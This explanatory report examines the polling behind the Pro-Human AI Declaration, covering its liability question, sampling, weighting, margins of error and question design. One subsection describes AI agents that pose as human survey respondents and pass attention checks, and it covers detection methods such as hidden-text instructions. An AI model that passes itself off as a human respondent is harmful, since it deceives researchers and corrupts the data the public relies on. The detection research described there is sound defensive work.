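# The Polling Behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration: What US Voters Were Asked About AI Guardrails and Company Liability

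## The declaration, its launch and the figures its organizers cited

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a list of 33 principles for companies that build artificial intelligence and the governments that oversee them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought together the groups that drafted it. On 4 March 2026, the institute released the declaration along with a survey of 1,004 likely US voters. One headline figure, reported in the institute's *New Poll* (2026), was that 72% of these voters believe AI companies should bear legal responsibility for harms.

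The institute had made headlines in 2023 with an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. The article also reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say the institute's "doomerism" would slow innovation and cede ground to China.

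Work on the declaration took several in-person gatherings and ended with a ratification meeting in New Orleans. The organizers' event page, Keep The Future Human's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dates that meeting to 26–28 January 2026. About 90 people attended, and 94% of them approved even the least popular position, according to Nguyen's article for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The organizers invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because corporate interests had come to dominate similar events.

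The principles fall under five themes: human control of AI, the danger of concentrated power, the protection of children and human relationships, personal freedom and agency, and the accountability of AI companies. Signatories come from the left and the right. They include Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. More than 40 organizations backed the text at its launch, according to NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026). The total is now 908 individuals and 313 organizations, according to the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Signing is a fairly loose commitment, since signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor body, attached its own statement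 with eight further demands, most of them about workers.

### What the accountability theme asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists seven principles under its fifth theme. Three of them, each one sentence long, deal with who is held responsible for harm.

The first provision would stop companies from using AI as a "liability shield". For example, a company that uses AI to screen insurance claims could not escape responsibility for a wrongful refusal by arguing that the software made the decision. The second makes developers (who build a system) and deployers (who put it to use) legally liable for defects, for misrepresenting what the system can do and for inadequate safety controls. Time limits on lawsuits would have to allow for harms that emerge slowly. The third calls for criminal penalties only for executives responsible for prohibited systems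 aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

The other four principles call for independent safety standards, limits on companies' influence over the rules that govern them, a way to trace why a system caused harm, and professional duties for AI that does the work of doctors, lawyers, therapists or financial advisers.

The declaration is much less specific than a draft law. For instance, it leaves open whether a developer that took every reasonable precaution would still have to pay. At least one signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted in its endorsement that some provisions on liability "will need elaboration" on the way to policy.

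### The headline figures

The declaration's website has a box of polling results beside the first theme. The box is headlined "Americans chose human control over speed by 8 to 1" and includes a graphic of the 80% that the ratio is based on, followed by three more percentages. The table compares each of these figures with the poll's toplines (the published questions and the overall percentage for each answer) in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026).

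| Figure on the website | Type of question | Full result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 (80%) for human control over speed | Choice between two statements | 80% to 10%, with 10% not sure |
| 73% want children protected from manipulative AI | Choice between two statements | 73% to 15%, with 11% not sure |
| 72% believe AI companies should be legally responsible for harms | Choice between two statements | 72% to 15%, with 13% not sure |
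| 69% want superintelligence prohibited until proven safe | Agreement with one statement | 45% strongly and 24% somewhat agree, 24% not sure, 9% disagree |

Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

The 8-to-1 ratio comes from a result of 80% to 10%, but the question covered more than the ratio's label suggests. Respondents chose between two programs. One combined human control with limits on concentrated power, protection of children, privacy rights and company accountability. The other combined fast development with light rules and narrow liability. A separate question about human control alone came out at 77% to 11%, or 7 to 1, and that result fits the headline better than the one the website used.

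The institute goes further in the opening line of its written summary of the poll, which says "more than eight in ten" voters back human oversight, reject careless development and want companies accountable for harm. The highest figure for any question in the summary that deals only with responsibility for harm is 77%. The institute also stresses agreement across parties. Between the two broad programs, 89% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose the first.

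The launch press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), uses none of the website's four figures. It cites 83% agreement that humanity must remain in control of AI and 77% agreement that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. It lists these as the most popular and second most popular principles without giving the basis for the ranking. The order can't rest on agreement percentages alone, because 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI systems.

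Of the news reports from the launch, The Verge's gave the poll the most attention. Nguyen named the pollster, Tavern Research, and wrote that the best-performing principle won 80% support and the worst-performing 69%. Both numbers are correct, but each is the share of respondents who chose one multi-part statement over another, not a score for a single principle. Nguyen's 69% is the share who preferred the statement against AI monopolies, which is a different result from the 69% on the website about superintelligence.

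NBC News and Dawn reported the launch without citing poll figures. NBC stated in an editor's note that the reporter's fellowship is from a journalism center that has received money from the institute, and that neither organization had input in the reporting.

### The institute's interest in the result

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the declaration and published the poll, was also paying for an advertising campaign in favor of AI regulation. The campaign, Protect What's Human, launched on 9 February 2026, ten days before the survey began. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reported that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (Cardinal & Pine, 2026) put North Carolina's share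 at $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads. The declaration's website sends people who want to join its mailing list to the campaign's site.

The institute's February announcement, made before the poll, described "massive bipartisan support" outside Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area for regulating AI. Javorsky told Nguyen that civil society groups gathered in a room may believe they are representative, but "you have to actually validate those with real people". That is a sensible reason to run a poll, but the institute was testing principles it had already committed to and hoped would do well.

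None of this makes the percentages false, and the institute published the questions, so anyone can compare them with the headlines. A sponsor usually influences a poll by choosing what to ask, how attractive to make the opposing view sound, and which results to put at the top of the page. For example, the website's box shows 69% support for a ban on superintelligence but leaves out the 24% who were not sure.

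### Terms from survey research

An **opt-in web panel** is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for small payments. They might join by clicking on an advertisement that offers gift cards. A **random-sample survey** selects its respondents by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a list of home addresses. Random-sample surveys can also run online. Courthouse News describes standing panels whose members pollsters recruit by randomly sampling addresses or phone numbers.

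Opt-in polls can be much less accurate than polls that select respondents at random. In December 2023 an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov appeared to find that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) judged the result almost certainly wrong and pointed to "bogus respondents", people who answer insincerely. The Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a broader test, in which three samples of each kind, totaling 29,937 adults, answered the same questionnaire in 2021. The title states the finding, and "probability-based" means randomly selected. Pew measured accuracy for US adults in general, so its result is a reason for caution about any one poll of likely voters but should not be used to correct that poll's figures. The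 launch poll drew its respondents from web panels, and the institute's method note does not mention random selection.

**Weighting** means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. Suppose a pollster reaches 40 women and 60 men in a population that is 52% women. Each woman then counts as 1.3 people and each man as 0.8. If 80% of the women and 70% of the men favor a law, weighting raises the overall support from 74% to about 75%. The launch poll's weights covered traits such as education and 2024 vote. Weighting can correct an imbalance the pollster knows about, but it does little if people who join survey panels differ from the rest of the population in some way nobody measured.

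The **margin of error** is the range, usually at 95% confidence, within which sampling chance alone could move a percentage. The launch poll's margin is 4.7 percentage points, so its 72% represents a range of about 67% to 77%. The website's 73%, 72% and 69% are therefore too close to rank reliably, but the gap between 72% and 15% is far too wide for chance to explain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a random-sample survey of 1,330 adults from the same weeks, has a margin of 3.5 points. The margin of error does not account for errors from other sources, such as a leading question or an unusual panel.

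A **paired-statement question** shows respondents two opposing statements and asks which they agree with more. An **agreement rating** shows them one statement and asks how strongly they agree or disagree. For example, a town might ask residents to choose between "build a new library" and "cut property taxes", or ask only whether they agree that the town should build a library. The library will probably get more support in the second version, which mentions no cost or alternative. The result of the first version also depends on which alternative is offered, since a library that beats a tax cut might still lose to a new clinic. Three of the website's figures come from paired statements and the fourth from a rating, so they shouldn't be compared on a single scale of popularity.

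### Terms from liability law

**Liability** is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. The criminal penalties in the declaration instead punish a person and need not compensate anyone. Legal systems set very different conditions for liability, as a hypothetical case can show. A health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug, and a user who follows the advice ends up in hospital.

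Under **negligence**, the company pays only if the user can show that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps because it never tested the chatbot on questions about doses. If the company tested thoroughly and the error still occurred, the user bears the cost. Under **strict liability**, the company pays whether or not it took reasonable care. A **safe harbor** protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. For instance, a law might bar lawsuits over any chatbot that passed an approved safety audit, so the user in the example could get nothing even after a real injury.

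A person who believes AI companies should be held responsible for harm could favor any of these arrangements. The question behind the 72% figure had two statements, and the one that 15% of voters preferred includes the terms "negligence" and "safe harbors" without defining them. Strict liability appears in neither statement.

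## Who was surveyed and how precise the results are

According to the Future of Life Institute's brief description of its methods, 1,004 likely voters from web panels answered the launch poll online on 19 and 20 February 2026. The pollster weighted their answers by gender, age, race, education, 2024 presidential vote and performance on attention checks, some of which asked about politicians and policies that do not exist. The toplines name neither the panels nor the polling firm, Tavern Research.

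### Who is in the sample

The panels were probably opt-in, and filling a sample of this size in two days probably favors members who often look for surveys. Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) covers almost the same number of voters, 1,002, over five days starting on the same date.

"Likely voter" has no standard definition. ABC News says in its polling standards that the voting population is unknown until an election happens, and it estimates who will vote from registration, intention to vote, past voting and several other factors. In July, Marquette Law School (2026) counted only people who were certain they would vote in November, a strict rule that 572 of its 1,076 adults met. The launch poll's toplines do not include how the poll defined a likely voter. The published questions cover voting in 2024 and 2020 but not plans for the 2026 midterms.

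People who say they voted in 2024 make up 95% of the launch poll's weighted sample, so the results mostly describe them. Of those voters, 50% chose Donald Trump and 48% Kamala Harris, which matches the election result because the pollster weighted the sample to it. By party, 36% are Democrats, 37% Republicans and 24% independents. The sample is 71% white, 11% Black and 11% Hispanic, and 37% have at least a bachelor's degree. The toplines don't include an age breakdown, although age was used in the weighting.

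Compared with all US adults, the largest group missing is people who do not vote. About 77% of registered voters turned out in 2024, according to *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew study of 11,114 opt-in respondents. Nonvoters include the remaining registered voters, as well as adults who never registered or are not citizens. They tend to be younger and less educated than voters. They make up only 5% of the launch poll, so the website's headline about what "Americans" chose is broader than the sample supports.

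Even the 95% figure depends on respondents' own reports. In Mercer's sample, 84% of people who called themselves registered voters said they had voted, well above the true figure. Campaign pollsters often check such claims against a voter file, a database of registered voters and the elections they voted in. The launch poll's method note doesn't mention such a check.

### What the weights correct and what they cost

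Weighting by past vote probably made the launch poll somewhat more accurate. When Mercer removed suspect respondents from the Pew sample, Harris led by 3 to 7 points, depending on the method of removal, in an election that Trump won by about 2. The genuine members of those panels evidently leaned Democratic. Harris voters in the launch poll supported AI rules more than Trump voters did, so a similar lean, if uncorrected, would have raised the poll's measure of support for rules.

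The cost of weighting is a larger margin of error. At 95% confidence, the margin for a result near 50% is 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For a simple random sample of 1,004 people, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, that comes to 3.1 points. The launch poll's stated margin is 4.7. Turning the formula around gives the number of equally weighted random respondents who would produce that margin:

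(0.98 ÷ 0.047)² ≈ 435

This is the effective sample size. Measured by sampling error alone, the launch poll is worth less than half of its nominal 1,004 interviews.

The loss happens because a few heavily weighted people can change the result a lot. Statisticians usually estimate the effective sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 100 respondents count as 1.6 people each and the other half as 0.4, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 136, so the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 136, or about 74.

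The institute has not published the launch poll's weights or the raw size of most groups. A comparable survey gives some idea of how much such weights can change a group's share of the sample. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (2026), which polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels and weighted them on the same five traits and on attention checks. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break answers down by group, show that only 55 respondents were Hispanic. Hispanic voters make up 11% of the weighted sample, so each of the 55 counts about double. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) imply that 184 respondents had not voted in 2024 or were unsure, and the weights reduce them from 18% of the sample to 5%.

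The table applies the same formula to other surveys from 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the only survey in the table that describes its panel as randomly selected.

| Survey | Respondents | Stated margin (points) | Effective sample size (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch poll, February | 1,004 likely voters | 4.7 | 435 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | 4.2 | 545 |
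| Echelon Insights, February | 1,002 likely voters | 3.5 | 785 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 adults | 3.5 | 790 |
| Marquette Law School, July | 1,076 adults | 3.2 | 940 |

The launch poll has the smallest effective sample of the five. Echelon's poll, taken the same week, has a far larger one even though it surveyed two fewer people. These gaps are approximate because pollsters don't all calculate margins in the same way. A wide stated margin can also be a sign of candor, since the institute could have ignored the weights and reported a margin of 3.1 points. For an opt-in panel, every figure in the last column depends on the generous assumption that the panel is a random sample, because nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included.

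### What the margin means for the 72%

The stated margin of 4.7 points applies to results near 50%, and the margin is smaller for results further from 50%. For the 72% who preferred the statement holding AI companies responsible, it is 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 435), or 4.2 points, which gives a range of roughly 68% to 76%.

The rival statement got 15%, so the lead is 57 points. Because both percentages come from the same people, the lead's margin of error has to be calculated separately. It is 1.96 × √((0.72 + 0.15 − 0.57²) ÷ 435), or about 7 points. Allowing for sampling error, the lead could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 64 points.

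Results for smaller groups are much less precise. AP-NORC (2026), a survey of 1,133 adults that began on the same day as the launch poll, has a margin of error of 4.0 points overall but 6.1 for Democrats, 6.4 for Republicans and 9.0 for independents. The launch poll gives no margins for groups. If Trump and Harris voters each make up a little under half of the effective sample, the margin for each is about 7 points. Support for the stricter of the two broad programs was 16 points higher among Harris voters, a large enough gap to distinguish the two groups despite those margins. The institute understates this gap when it writes that Harris voters show "slightly stronger support" for oversight.

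### Careless and false answers

None of these calculations accounts for people who answer without reading or who lie to get paid. The launch poll used attention checks to guard against them. A pollster might, for example, ask for an opinion of an invented senator and give less weight to anyone who offers one. The poll's questions about real politicians include the option "Not sure/never heard of", which would be the right answer for an invented one. The toplines don't include the fictional items, the share of respondents who failed them, or how much a failure reduced a respondent's weight.

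Mercer tested a similar defense in November 2024. The survey included four trap questions to which the honest answer was certain to be no. Two of them asked whether respondents used Fizzypress, a made-up social media platform, and whether they had visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had been to the space station, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

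Removing that 18% helped a good deal. The share of respondents who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes-or-no questions fell from 7% to 1%, and nonsensical or off-topic written answers fell from 12% to 7%. The traps were less effective against people who pick whatever comes first. Across 13 questions, moving an answer from the bottom of the list to the top raised its share by an average of 7 points in the full sample and 3 points after the removal.

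Statement order matters for the launch poll because the toplines list the institute's position as Statement A in all six paired-statement questions and don't record whether the pollster rotated the two. If Statement A always came first, careless respondents would have inflated support for it. Going by Mercer's averages, the effect would be a few points, which is small compared with a 57-point lead.

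Those results may not apply exactly to the launch poll, which reduced the weight of people who failed its checks, whereas Mercer removed them. A question about an invented politician is also a less reliable check than one about space travel, because an honest respondent might confuse the name with a real one. Mercer notes that many attention checks miss most bogus respondents and catch some genuine ones. Voter-file matching did even worse in the Pew test, where it removed many honest people who didn't want to give their names, and the average order effect rose to 9 points.

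False answers also distort some groups' results more than others'. Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and they tend to say they voted for whoever won. In the Pew sample, the people who said yes to nearly everything favored Trump by 30 points, while in an earlier Pew study of the 2020 election such people claimed to have voted for Biden. Any bogus respondents who got through the launch poll's checks are therefore likely to be mostly among its Trump voters. This is a problem for a poll that emphasizes agreement across parties, and weighting by 2024 vote can't fix it because the weights rely on the vote each person reports.

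### Answers generated by AI

Attention checks are even weaker against language models, which read every question. Models can handle typical checks "arguably better than humans can", according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent built to take surveys and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person (abstract reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025). An agent like this could presumably pass a check about a fictional senator by choosing "never heard of".

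Researchers dispute how often this happens in real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that critics conflate a person who gets help from a chatbot with an autonomous agent that has to build up a believable account history on a panel. Running such an agent is much harder, and they see no evidence that it happens at scale. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of the researchers works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another has advised it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports on research that traced many apparent bots to people abroad with little English who were filling in surveys for money.

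Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents and to respondents from seven online platforms. Five tests separated people from agents well, but an ordinary attention check did not. The best test examined typing, for example whether keystrokes were too fast or too even. The other four included instructions in invisible text that only a machine would read, and questions that AI can answer but most people cannot.

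Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures may have been people who pasted in text or looked things up. The Prolific result supports Rothschild and colleagues about that one company, but it doesn't extend to panels in general. The launch poll's panels are unnamed, so its failure rate could be anywhere in that range. Its published questions are also all multiple choice, so a typing test couldn't be used on them.

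Most genuine respondents would still favor holding companies responsible even if many of the answers were fake and every fake respondent chose that side. If 41% of the weighted answers were fake, the worst rate that Zhang and colleagues found, the genuine answers would split 31 to 15 out of 59, or 53% to 25%. That is a majority, but a much weaker result than 72%. If 18% were fake, the share that fell for Mercer's traps, the split would be 66% to 18%. Both calculations are deliberately extreme, because fake respondents would not all choose the same side.

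### The people who join panels

The launch poll wasn't weighted by AI use or time spent online, so the weighting can't correct for differences between the sample and the public on those traits. Panel members may well use AI more than most people do, which would probably lower the poll's measured support for rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from the same weeks, 60% of heavy AI users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of light users. Other differences could raise measured support, but nobody has measured them for this sample.

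Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both random and opt-in samples. Pew Research Center relies on random selection, but Courtney Kennedy, then its head of methods, said in Pew's *Q&A* on threats to polling that opt-in polls can come close to random-sample ones when the aim is only to measure the whole public's opinion on a topic. Kennedy warned that opt-in polls produce errors for young adults and for rare behaviors and beliefs. The 72% is closer to a measure of the whole public's opinion, so it is safer than a launch-poll figure for voters under 30 would be.

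## The 72% figure and the other choices between two statements

The 72% figure comes from question 19 of the launch poll, which asked respondents to choose between two statements. In the Future of Life Institute's topline results, 72% chose Statement A, 15% chose Statement B and 13% were not sure.

### What question 19 asked

Statement A has four sentences. The first makes the people and companies that build AI "responsible for harms it causes". The second rules out using AI as an excuse to "dodge blame or legal duty". The third calls for clear safety standards, real oversight and honest reporting of failures. The last adds that responsibility should be "even stronger" in high-stakes areas, without naming any.

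Statement B, which is slightly shorter, would focus accountability on "real negligence and fraud". It says sweeping liability and harsh penalties will make teams "afraid to ship" (release products) and push innovation elsewhere. It proposes simple standards, safe harbors for builders who act in good faith, and oversight that is "light and fast".

Both statements include standards and some oversight, and both would hold AI companies accountable for at least some harm. Respondents had no option to exempt companies from all liability, because even Statement B keeps liability for negligence and fraud. The 87% of voters who chose either statement therefore chose some company liability. The statements differ over how far liability should extend beyond negligence and fraud, and over how closely to supervise the companies.

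In the earlier example, a company's thoroughly tested health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Statement A seems to make the company responsible, since the statement includes no requirement to prove fault. Statement B would probably protect the company. But Statement A does not explicitly require a careful company to pay. A respondent could take "responsible" in a moral sense, or assume that "legal duty" means whatever duties the law already imposes.

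### What a choice of Statement A reveals

Question 19 combines a choice about liability with a choice about oversight. With two positions on each issue, there are four possible combinations, but the question offers only two.

| Preferred liability | With strong oversight | With light oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, going beyond negligence | Statement A | No matching statement |
| Focused on negligence and fraud | No matching statement | Statement B |

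A doctor might think companies should pay only when they have been careless, but also want a government agency to inspect powerful AI systems before release. The doctor would agree with Statement B on liability and Statement A on oversight. A shop owner who distrusts regulators might want no new ones, but still want AI companies to pay for every injury their products cause, however careful they were. That is strict liability, which fits the first sentence of Statement A, but the shop owner would also want the light oversight in Statement B.

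Neither statement fits either person, so each has to pick the closer one or answer "not sure". If both care more about oversight than liability, the doctor picks Statement A and the shop owner picks Statement B. The doctor is then counted in the 72% who want companies held responsible, while the shop owner, who wants much tougher liability, is not.

Very different electorates could therefore produce the same 72%. In one, everyone who chose Statement A wants liability that goes beyond negligence. In another, only 40% of voters want that, while another 32% want liability only for negligence but choose Statement A for its oversight.

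A YouGov experiment from February 2022 gives some idea of how often people agree with parts of both sides. YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens to choose between two statements about COVID-19. Of these, 51% chose "We need to learn to live with it and get back to normal" and 39% chose "we need to do more to vaccinate, wear masks and test." YouGov also asked them about each part of each statement separately.

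At least 90% of the people who chose each statement agreed with every part of it. But 66% of those who chose the statement about doing more also agreed that "we need to get back to normal". Among those who chose the other statement, 36% also wanted more testing and 31% wanted to keep existing precautions.

If voters treated question 19 similarly, most of the 72% believe that AI builders should be responsible for harm. But many might also accept parts of Statement B, such as a focus on negligence or some protection for companies that act in good faith. The comparison has limits, because almost everyone had an opinion about masks by 2022, while few voters have had reason to think about safe harbors.

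People may also respond to only part of a long statement. *Double Barreled Questions* (Menold, 2020) reports two randomized experiments that compared questions containing two ideas with versions containing one. The answers differed, and Menold concluded that respondents may focus on one idea and disregard the other. Someone might choose Statement A because of the line about excuses and pay little attention to the rest.

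The evidence on this is mixed. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* describes a test of 2,234 adults in the United States and Britain, who answered either a standard personality questionnaire or a simplified version with one idea per item. The simplified version measured personality no better, and did worse on some tests. But the paired ideas in the standard questionnaire were usually close in meaning, as in "cold and uncaring", so it hardly matters which one a person answers. Liability and oversight differ much more in meaning, so Menold's warning is more relevant to question 19.

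### How the institute summarized the answer

The declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, summarizes the result as 72% who "believe AI companies should be legally responsible for harms". This summary omits the safety standards, the oversight and the rival statement. It also adds "legally" to "responsible", while Statement A calls builders only "responsible" and mentions the law only in the sentence about excuses.

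More than half of the other 28% chose a statement that keeps companies liable for negligence and fraud, and the rest were unsure. A reader of the website could easily but wrongly conclude that this 28% think companies should not be legally responsible.

The Future of Life Institute's written summary is more informative. It mentions the standards and the oversight, and describes the other side as wanting accountability focused "narrowly" on negligence and fraud, with safe harbors. "Narrowly" is the institute's word, and the summary omits Statement B's argument about innovation. Still, readers will understand that voters were comparing two approaches.

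A fair one-sentence summary might be that 72% preferred broad responsibility with real oversight to a focus on negligence and fraud with light oversight. A separate agreement rating supports the website's wording more directly, because 73% agreed that developers and deployers should bear legal liability for defects and certain other failures.

### The other five pairs

Question 19 was the fifth of six pairs of statements. The first four covered the declaration's other themes, and the sixth combined all five themes.

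| Question | Statement A | Statement B | A | B | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Humans control AI and can switch it off; builders are honest about its abilities | AI runs more independently, and safety comes from engineering and quick fixes | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| 16 | No AI monopolies; wide sharing of benefits; the public guides big decisions | Top AI will concentrate because it is costly to build, and policy should not punish size | 69% | 16% | 15% |
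| 17 | AI does not replace human relationships; children get extra protection; chatbots undergo testing | AI can be a tutor, coach or companion for users who want one | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| 18 | No legal rights for AI; strong data rights for people; no tricks or pressure | Innovation is the default, and regulation follows only after clear harm | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| 19 | Builders are responsible for harm, with safety standards and real oversight | Accountability focuses on negligence and fraud, with safe harbors and light oversight | 72% | 15% | 13% |
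| 20 | Humans stay in charge, with limits on power, protection for families, privacy rights and accountability | AI develops fast, with few barriers, narrow liability and markets deciding what works | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Question 20, the source of the website's "8 to 1" figure, did better than the monopoly question, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

In several of the pairs, one statement includes a demand that the other doesn't dispute. Based on question 17, the website reports that 73% "want children protected from manipulative AI". But Statement B in that question doesn't mention children. It defends AI companions for users who want them and accepts clear labels, so a parent could choose it and still want strong protection for children. Similarly, Statement A in question 18 opposes legal rights for AI, but nothing in Statement B supports them. In both questions, the undisputed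 demand makes Statement A more appealing.

Question 16 mixes a prediction with a preference. A voter could accept Statement B's claim that the cost of computing power will concentrate AI in a few companies, and want strict antitrust enforcement for that reason. This voter would probably choose Statement A despite agreeing with much of Statement B's reasoning.

The institute's position is Statement A in all six pairs as printed. Coming first gives it a small advantage, and using the same order throughout also makes careless answers harder to detect. A person who clicks "Statement A" six times out of habit gives the same answers as a person who supports control of AI on every issue. If the institute's position had been Statement A in three pairs and Statement B in the other three, habitual clickers would have given contradictory answers and been easier to spot.

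The overall pair also came last in the printed order. Its Statement A repeats themes from the five pairs that respondents had just answered, and earlier answers can influence later ones. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2008 poll in which 66% of people wanted Republican leaders to work with Barack Obama when that question came first, compared with 81% when the question followed one about whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. A wish to be consistent with earlier answers may similarly have raised the 80% in question 20.

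Question order can also have the opposite effect. Pew notes that when a general question follows a specific one, people sometimes leave the specific matter out of their general answer to avoid repeating themselves. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes experiments on abortion and driving standards in which the order changed answers to the general question but not to the specific one. By that evidence, question 20 is more susceptible to order effects than question 19.

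Question 15 was the first pair, and respondents preferred Statement A by 77% to 11%. Making repeated choices therefore cannot explain most of the support in the later pairs.

### How Trump and Harris voters answered

The institute has published a split by 2024 vote for only one pair, question 20. Among Harris voters, 89% chose Statement A. Among Trump voters, 73% chose Statement A and 14% chose Statement B, which leaves 13% unsure. The institute has not published the share of Harris voters who chose Statement B, but it must be below 10%, given how few people in the whole sample did.

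No crosstabs for question 19 are public, and the institute's written summary links only to the toplines. The institute or its pollster must have the data, since someone calculated the split for question 20. Publishing crosstabs would not be unusual. The AI Policy Institute, for example, released 82 pages of them for its June poll of likely voters, with columns for party and 2024 vote.

The toplines limit how Trump voters can have answered question 19. In the weighted sample, 95% of respondents voted and half of those chose Trump, so his voters made up about 47% of the sample. Even if every respondent who chose Statement B or "not sure" was a Trump voter, Statement A would still have won among Trump voters, by about 41% to 32%.

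The real lead was almost certainly larger. If the gap between the two groups was 16 points, as it was on question 20, roughly 64% of Trump voters and 80% of Harris voters chose Statement A on question 19. The gap on liability could easily be wider or narrower than the gap on AI policy as a whole, so these figures are estimates.

The institute stresses that no majority of either group chose fast development with minimal regulation on any issue. This follows from the toplines alone, because Statement B got at most 16% of the sample in any pair. Even if all of those people had voted for Trump, they would be only about a third of Trump voters. The published 73% for question 20 is much better evidence of agreement across parties.

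Just before the first pair, respondents had also given their opinions of Joe Biden, Trump, Harris and JD Vance. Questions about politicians can affect the answers that follow. In December 2008, Pew found that 88% of people were dissatisfied with the country when asked right after a question about President George W. Bush, compared with 78% otherwise. If the launch poll's opening questions made respondents think in more partisan terms, they probably widened the gap between Trump and Harris voters, so agreement across parties may be slightly stronger than it appears in the poll.

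### The case for and against the format

Pew recommends asking people to choose between alternative statements rather than whether they agree with a single one. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which Pew notes is more common among those with less education. In an example from Kalton and Schuman, 59.6% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When other respondents were given the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame, only 43.2% disagreed, though the two figures should have matched. This tendency cannot inflate the 72% in the same way, because respondents could not agree with both statements.

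Another strength is that Statement B presents a real objection. Opponents of broad liability argue that it discourages companies from releasing useful products. Voters who chose Statement A had at least read that argument, which a single-statement question would not have included.

The launch poll also offered "not sure" on every pair, so respondents had less reason to guess. Kalton and Schuman report experiments in which 30% of people gave opinions on proposed laws that few, if any, of them could have known about. Offering "no opinion" cut that share to 10% or less.

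Even so, 13% is a small share for a question with undefined legal terms. In *Fair Response Choices*, the pollster Alan Kay (2004) takes a low rate of "don't know" answers as a sign that people understood the choice. He was discussing two long questions on defense spending, where the rates were 2% and 3%. For question 19, it is at least as likely that many people skipped over the legal terms and chose the side that sounded more responsible.

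The format's main weakness is that its result depends on the rival statement. Kalton and Schuman found that adding a substantive alternative to a question often changes the answers a great deal, sometimes because it raises new issues and so changes the choice itself. Different counterarguments may also produce different answers, according to *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales*, which summarizes the same line of research. In Statement B, the burden falls on development teams and "innovation". A warning that liability would raise prices, or take free chatbots away from people who rely on them, might have won more than 15%.

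The wording probably favors Statement A too. Statement A uses plain, attractive phrases such as "honest reporting", while Statement B uses the language of lawyers and software developers. Few voters are likely to sympathize much with a team that is "afraid to ship". Pew advises pollsters to avoid jargon and to watch for words that provoke an emotional reaction.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that has also endorsed the declaration, used a much simpler pair of statements in its own poll. It asked whether states should be able to pass their own AI laws, and gave one position and one reason on each side. It also asked which view came closer "even if neither is exactly right". The launch poll has no such phrase to prepare people for an imperfect fit. Respondents favored state laws by 57% to 24%. That margin is narrower than any in the launch poll, but the subject is also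 different, so the simpler format may not be the reason.

Kay's quick test for a pair like question 19 is to swap the halves of the two statements and see whether the new versions make sense. Kay applied it to a 1997 question in which one statement combined approval of public skepticism about the federal government with a warning about the government's size, and the other combined disapproval of that skepticism with a wish to improve government. Kay judged the question unsound because many people could approve of the skepticism and still want to improve government. Question 19 has the same fault, since the doctor's and the shop owner's positions are both sensible.

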